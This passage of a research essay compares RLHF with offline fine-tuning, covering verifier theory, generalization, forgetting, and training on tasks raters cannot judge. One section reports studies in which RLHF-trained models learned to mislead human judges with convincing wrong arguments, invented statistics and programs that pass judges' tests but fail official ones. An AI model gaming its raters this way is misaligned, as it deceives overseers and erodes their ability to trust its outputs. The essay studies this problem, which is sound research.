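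RLHF could do better if the reward model separated good responses from bad ones by a wider margin, or if developers weakened the penalty. It could also do better if the reward model gave higher scores to nearly correct routes. The policy could then improve in small steps, each making the next improvement more likely to appear among its samples.

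## Demonstrations, checkable answers and longer tasks

Reinforcement learning often beats offline training even without preference comparisons, as on math problems where a program checks the final answer. The offline method is then usually SFT on correct solutions. The checker gives the online learner new information, so these results don't explain why reinforcement learning wins when both methods use the same data. But they show which explanations hold outside human preferences.

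### Imitating solutions or learning to check them

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that learning to check solutions can take far less data than learning to imitate them. One learner copies n solutions from an expert. The other gets n solutions labeled with their rewards, fits a verifier to them, and improves its policy against that verifier. Each response may use up to H tokens, and its reward is the number of tokens left once it has reached the right answer. Leaving out constants, the learners fall short of a good policy by these amounts:

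- **Imitation:** at least H/√n
- **Learned verifier:** at most H/n

The result holds only if the base model's solutions to a problem vary widely in reward, which makes imitation hard. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution with a reward well above its own average, so that the verifier has something good to select.

Suppose a problem has two possible openings, and only one leads quickly to the answer. The expert uses the better opening 55% of the time. In 100 demonstrations, the worse one still has about a 13% chance of appearing more often, because the error in an estimated frequency shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A few reward labels would show which opening works. More generally, if one candidate verifier is perfect, the learner can discard any that mislabels an example, and the error rate of the rest falls as 1/n, where n is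 now the number of labeled examples.

If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H. The maximum reward grows too, so the larger gap does not by itself show that longer tasks favor reinforcement learning.

| H | n | Imitation, H/√n | Verifier, H/n | Gap as a share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

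With n fixed at 10,000, the gap is the same share of the maximum at both lengths.

In the theorem, the verifier-based method does better because reward labels contain information that demonstrations lack. The theorem doesn't assume that judging is simpler than producing, so it isn't a version of the generation–verification hypothesis. It also doesn't show that DPO should do worse than RLHF, because DPO learns from labels too, including which responses lost.

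Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified task and on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MATH, they used the verifier to pick the best of several samples, without any reinforcement learning. SFT can still do better when a model's solutions vary little.

### New rules and unfamiliar tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2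 model and used the same amount of computation.

| Task under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are success rates, and the navigation scores are per-step accuracy. Reinforcement learning failed on the card game without SFT beforehand, because the base model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. It also couldn't rescue a checkpoint that SFT had overtrained.

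Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found a simpler cause, which was that the model had learned during SFT to ignore instructions that never varied. When they told the trained model to use new names for the moves but scored its answers by the old names, its success rate was close to normal, so it could still solve the puzzle.

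Renaming the moves at random in each training example largely fixed this. Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these benchmarks. However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had trained on each task with reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether SFT does worse simply because it gets too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had sampled eight per problem. SFT scored nearly as well as reinforcement learning when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number that reinforcement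 learning had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made the two equal, perhaps because many of those attempts contained sound intermediate steps.

SFT on solutions from the reinforcement-learned model generalized better than SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it beat reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues also had a language model label the methods used in each solution, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. They argue that these rare methods are what carries over to new tasks.

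Answer format may account for part of the original gap. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, while the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A score this far below chance suggests that the grader often couldn't find an answer in the expected form.

These challenges favor the explanation based on gaps in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about vision-language models and proposes filtering the SFT data. But SFT's best results relied on solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to find. Those results show that SFT can teach a model such solutions, but they don't show that SFT would have produced the same solutions without reinforcement learning.

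These results also contrast with those of Tang and colleagues, who failed to train a policy offline on responses from a finished online run. That run used a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses, which SFT never does.

### Staying close to the starting model

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. When models trained with the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

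The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, whichever method had trained it, and 71% in the language models.

The three-response example shows why on-policy training stays closer to the reference. Suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong, so any policy that never answers A earns the full reward. The closest such policy to the reference gives B 0.6 and C 0.4, which preserves their original ratio and has a KL divergence of 0.69. If the demonstrations contain only C, SFT moves all the probability to C, and the divergence is 1.61.

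Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully rewarded policy under suitable conditions. They treat each update as keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps on three separate logits don't quite do this, because they favor whichever correct response is already more common. When A has fallen to 1%, B is at 82% and C at 17%. The divergence is then 0.76, still less than half of SFT's.

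Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, so the researchers separated the two factors on the chemistry questions.

| | No wrong answers | With wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy's own responses** | Little forgetting | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
| **Fixed responses** | More forgetting (SFT) | More forgetting (SimPO) |

This favors the explanation based on training on the current model's own responses. But fixed data can work as well if it leads to a policy close to the original. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched reinforcement learning.

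The result explains forgetting better than it explains RLHF's advantage, because it compares models that do equally well on the new task, while RLHF usually does better on the task. Tang and colleagues also found that online training outperformed offline training at equal KL divergence. Less forgetting could still help on broad benchmarks, and may partly explain why DPO lowered coding scores in Ivison and colleagues' experiments while PPO raised them.

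### Judges trained on the policy's own responses

When no program can check an answer, a language model can judge it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 hard-to-check math problems without reference answers. The judges reasoned in text before scoring each answer. Some judges had first been trained to predict correctness labels from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the policy's average score on five math competitions.

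| Judge | Responses used to train the judge | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The policy's own | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | The policy's own | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B's | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B's | 40.4 |

Every judge in the table improved the policy, even the untrained judge that was the same model as the policy. This fits a generation–verification gap, since the model improved from its own judgments without new labels. But the judge's reasoning also added computation, which could produce the same gain.

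Training the judge helped only when the judge was large and learned from the policy's own responses. Judges trained on other models' responses became more accurate on such responses, but the policies trained with them did slightly worse than the one trained with the untrained judge. This favors the view that a reward model needs training data with good coverage of the responses it will score.

The evidence for that last comparison is weak. The judge trained on the policy's responses scored only 1.5 points higher than the untrained one, and most of that difference came from a single competition. The trained judge's labels also came from a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't hold the data constant.

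Automatic checkers make mistakes too, so the rewards they give are sometimes wrong. The same paper tested several on 168 answers that two standard checkers had marked differently. One checker agreed with human graders on 83% of them, but using it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with complicated answers lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. Using a checker that agreed on 95% raised the score to 31.8.

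### Longer tasks

If policies perform poorly because they must plan ahead while a reward model scores only the result, the online advantage should grow with task length. Research on imitation gives another reason to expect this. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and can't recover will fail about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. An on-policy learner trains on its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 result that on-policy learning can do better than offline learning even when the same expert supervises both.

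Experiments with several turns give only indirect support. Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answer to a card problem after feedback from a checker and varied the number of attempts while keeping total computation the same.

| Attempts allowed | Gain under the new rule, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

Reinforcement learning gained more when the model had more turns, but the researchers didn't train an SFT model for each number of turns. Extra attempts also brought extra feedback, so the larger gains may come from the added information rather than the longer task. SFT kept up with reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle that takes many moves, which suggests that longer tasks don't always favor reinforcement learning. However, the SFT model learned from demonstrations by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

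Swamy and colleagues' experiment with two-word summaries is the closest thing to a controlled test of length in preference learning. Its result fits the prediction, but the experiment compares only two lengths and doesn't rule out gaps in the data as the cause.

The answer also depends on how one measures the advantage. In the text version of the navigation task, accuracy per step was 80.8% before reinforcement learning and 91.8% after it. If errors were independent and any error made the whole route fail, success rates on ten-step routes would be 12% and 43%, a gap of 31 points. On 50-step routes, both models would nearly always fail, and the gap would shrink to about one point.

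Long responses also make old samples harder to use. Suppose each token of a response is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the policy that generated it. The whole response is then 2.7 times as likely if it has 100 tokens, but about 21,000 times as likely if it has 1,000. Methods that reweight old responses by this ratio become very noisy.

In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) avoid the ratio by comparing penalized rewards among responses to the same prompt. When the number of updates between sampling rounds rose from 8 to 128, GRPO's accuracy on math fell and their method's did not. Without regular updates to the reference policy, however, their method's average score fell from 46.6 to 33.0. Liu and colleagues also needed frequent reference updates to make offline training competitive. Part of the disadvantage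 of old data on long responses therefore comes from the training algorithm, and a better algorithm can remove that part without fresher samples.

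## Training on tasks that raters cannot judge

Software can check a math answer, and most people can recognize a good summary of a forum post. But a rater with ten minutes may miss the bug in a long program or the flaw in a research plan, and so approve a response that isn't good. The theorems showing that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy hold whether or not the labels are right. An explanation of RLHF's advantage therefore mainly explains why raters prefer its responses. Whether those responses are also better depends on the kind of mistakes raters make.

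### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters accidentally reverse 30% of their labels. A response with a reward lead of 1, which should win 73% of comparisons, now wins 59%. That is still a majority, so enough data will reveal the right order, but it takes nearly eight times as many comparisons. The errors also shrink the fitted reward gap from 1 to 0.37, which more data does not correct. This acts much like a stronger KL penalty, and developers can offset it by lowering β. Accordingly, iterative DPO kept its lead over offline DPO when Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels.

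Errors that raters share are different. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct and a fifth sound confident, with no connection between the two. Raters add 1 to the reward of a confident answer. They also add something for a correct one, but less on harder problems, where they notice fewer mistakes. With β = 0.5, the optimal policies are:

| Reward raters give for correctness | Correct answers | Confident answers |
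|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy problems) | 88% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 65% |
| 0 (raters can't tell) | 50% | 65% |

In the last row, training more than triples the share of confident answers without making more answers correct. Lowering β to 0.1 would make almost every answer confident. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only measure their preference for confident answers more precisely.

Correcting a shared error requires some labels that don't contain it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work that combines many biased labels from AI models with a small number of good human labels. Under certain conditions, this combination can provably recover human preferences. It helps as long as careful experts can judge at least some of the responses without making the same mistake.

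### What the explanations predict

The explanations based on gaps in the data and on training on the current model's own responses don't require accurate labels. If either is right, raters should still prefer RLHF's responses to those from offline fine-tuning, even on tasks they judge badly. The KL penalty would limit how far the policy moves towards responses that raters wrongly prefer, but also how far it moves towards good answers. Exploration could make the problem worse, because a policy that searches widely for high-scoring responses is more likely to find ones that fool raters, and new labels from the same raters would then reinforce those responses.

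The generation–verification hypothesis doesn't necessarily predict that RLHF's advantage shrinks as judging gets harder, because a reward model learns what raters choose, which may be much simpler than what is correct. A rater who can't follow an argument may go by its length and tone, and a network can learn that rule easily. RLHF could then keep its full lead in raters' approval while its lead in correctness disappeared. The lead in approval should shrink only if raters' choices become erratic or complicated. Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L experiment resembles this case, because the reward depended on a reference summary that the reward model never saw.

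To test these predictions, researchers need to measure approval and correctness separately.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used PPO to train models on two kinds of task that are hard for raters to judge. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs for APPS problems. The researchers then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after training.

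The judges had three minutes for each question about a passage, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. For the passages, the training reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

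| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless either.

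The trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious flaws. Their arguments were less likely to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and their invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Their incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed a judge's first test.

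However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs. They argue the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and may account for a significant portion of the results. After fixing the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

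As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward instead of the flawed one. Correctness improved, and the models misled judges far less often. Wen and colleagues took this as a sign that their implementation worked. But training on the true reward doesn't involve a learned reward model, so the check couldn't detect problems with one.

The judges in this study approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, so a policy can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. But because of the bugs, the size of the increase is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The study also has no offline DPO run, so it can't show whether RLHF misleads people more than offline training on the same judgments would.

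### Weak supervisors

If reward models favor simple functions, they might learn to judge answers better than the raters who trained them. Suppose raters judge easy problems by correctness and hard ones by tone. A reward model that learned "correct answers are better" from the easy problems could apply this rule to the hard ones, scoring correct answers higher even where raters preferred a wrong answer for its tone.

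But the rule that best fits the whole dataset is the one the raters used, including their reliance on tone, and a flexible reward model would learn that rule with enough data. The hopeful outcome therefore depends on the reward model being too simple to learn the raters' mistakes, or on leaving the hard comparisons out of its training data. Researchers have tried both training on mistaken labels and leaving hard problems out.

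Burns and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model in place of a fallible human and fine-tuned a larger model on its labels, mistakes included. They measured how much this closed the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, half of the gap has closed.

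The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors, so they didn't simply copy their supervisors' mistakes. The results were weakest on the task closest to RLHF, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Training on the small model's labels closed only about 10% of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%. A small model's mistakes may differ from those of a person misled by a fluent argument, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward model would avoid favoring answers that are persuasive but wrong.

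### Learning from easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They divided the MATH competition problems into easy (levels 1 to 3) and hard (levels 4 and 5), and used solutions and labels only for the easy ones. Their reward models scored each step of a solution. For hard problems, the policy's only reward during training came from a reward model trained on easy ones.

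The table shows the accuracy of Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment used two sets of training solutions: PRM800K, with steps labeled by people, and MetaMath, with labels from an automatic method.

| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems | 42.0% | 12.2% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
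| Iterative DPO, all problems | – | – | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| PPO, easy problems, final answers only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, all problems, with reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the best of these models reached 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on problems of every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the 262 hard problems in the test, PPO solved only seven more than SFT with PRM800K and three more with MetaMath. Including hard problems in iterative DPO lowered the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. These results give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning can turn judgments of easy problems into skill at hard ones.

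Reward models helped more when they only chose among samples. The researchers used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% this way with 1,024 samples per problem. Models of the same size that had also trained on easy problems reached between 43% and 46% with majority voting over 256 samples. Weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

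The same was true in programming, where a reward model trained on introductory APPS problems picked the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single sample to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from 0% to 3%.

So judgment carried over from easy problems to hard ones, at least well enough to choose between solutions the policy could already produce. A policy that solves about one hard problem in eight may rarely produce the solutions it needs to learn from. Today's models are far stronger, so reinforcement learning might now gain more from the same reward signal.

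Math also suits this approach unusually well. Valid steps look much alike in hard and easy solutions, so a reward model can score both by the same standard. By contrast, Razin and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing on math after training on chat.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, describes choosing among prompts from three datasets for use with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. On the original response pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses was widest in HelpSteer3. But when the policy trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, which are broader and more complex, the reward model scored the new responses inconsistently. Reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The developers used HH-RLHF prompts for the final model. This was a practical choice and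 not a controlled test, but it shows that a reward model can separate familiar responses clearly and still score new ones unreliably.

### Models that judge their own answers

When people can't judge a response, the model that wrote it might be able to. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them using its own judgments, on tasks with known answers such as GSM8K. The gap is this improvement, and it is negative when the model tends to keep its worse answers.

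The table shows relative gaps, in percent, for the Qwen 1.5 family on GSM8K with one choice of filter. In the first method, the model judges a solution by the probability it gives to the word "Correct". In the second, it reasons in text and then gives a score.

| Model size | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −1.62 | −0.01 |
| 1.8B | 2.36 | 0.95 |
| 4B | 4.55 | 2.14 |
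| 7B | 7.46 | 1.84 |
| 14B | −6.09 | 1.69 |
| 32B | −2.30 | 1.84 |
| 72B | 4.61 | 2.47 |

With the first method, the 7-billion-parameter model gained the most, but models of the next two sizes did worse than they would have without filtering. The second method was more reliable but usually gave smaller gains. The generation–verification gap a developer can use therefore depends on both the task and how the model judges.

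No one would have noticed the negative numbers without the true answers. A developer whose raters can't check the responses has no direct way to tell whether a model's self-judgments help or hurt.

How well a model judges its own answers also depends on what it already knows. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, the models could recognize those facts before they could state them, but they could not recognize them without that training.

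### Judging research proposals

Research planning is a harder test because there are no known correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who first scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

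Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

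The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Being better at other tasks therefore doesn't reliably make a model a better judge on this one.

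The comparison with people isn't quite even, since the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. The ten researchers could also be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model might disagree with them because it had better judgment, although the models' mistakes make that unlikely as a general explanation.

One of those mistakes was systematic. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models still weighted this heavily when both proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points. The sample is small, but if a judge has this bias, averaging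 more of its verdicts would make the result more consistently wrong.

In 17% of the researchers' disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second look can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, and in 21%, they gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. More raters would help with misreadings, but they can't settle what research is for or how well a technique will work when nobody yet knows.

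Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reward model trained on the same preferences might learn similar shortcuts, but the study didn't train one.

Models do much better at safety research when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced these problems, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could try an idea and see its score, so they didn't need to judge in advance which idea was better.

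### Hopeful and skeptical readings

One optimistic view is that judging changes less with difficulty than solving does. If a hard task breaks down into steps that people can judge on easier tasks, a reward model could keep checking those steps when raters can no longer judge the whole task. Sun and colleagues' voting results support this for competition math. They are much weaker evidence for tasks beyond any human expert, because people could already solve every problem in the study and the researchers had only withheld the answers.

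On the skeptical reading, many important tasks don't break down this way, so a reward model has little to learn from except raters' habits. The features that make RLHF effective would then take the policy further in the wrong direction than offline training would. This also goes beyond the evidence, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare RLHF with offline training, and the TASTE experiments didn't train a policy.

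A direct test would use problems with known answers and give groups of raters different amounts of time to compare responses. Researchers would train one policy with offline DPO and another with two-stage RLHF on each group's comparisons, then measure approval and correctness separately. If RLHF lost its lead in correctness as rating time shrank but kept its lead in approval, its advantage would lie in learning what raters reward, whether or not the raters are right.
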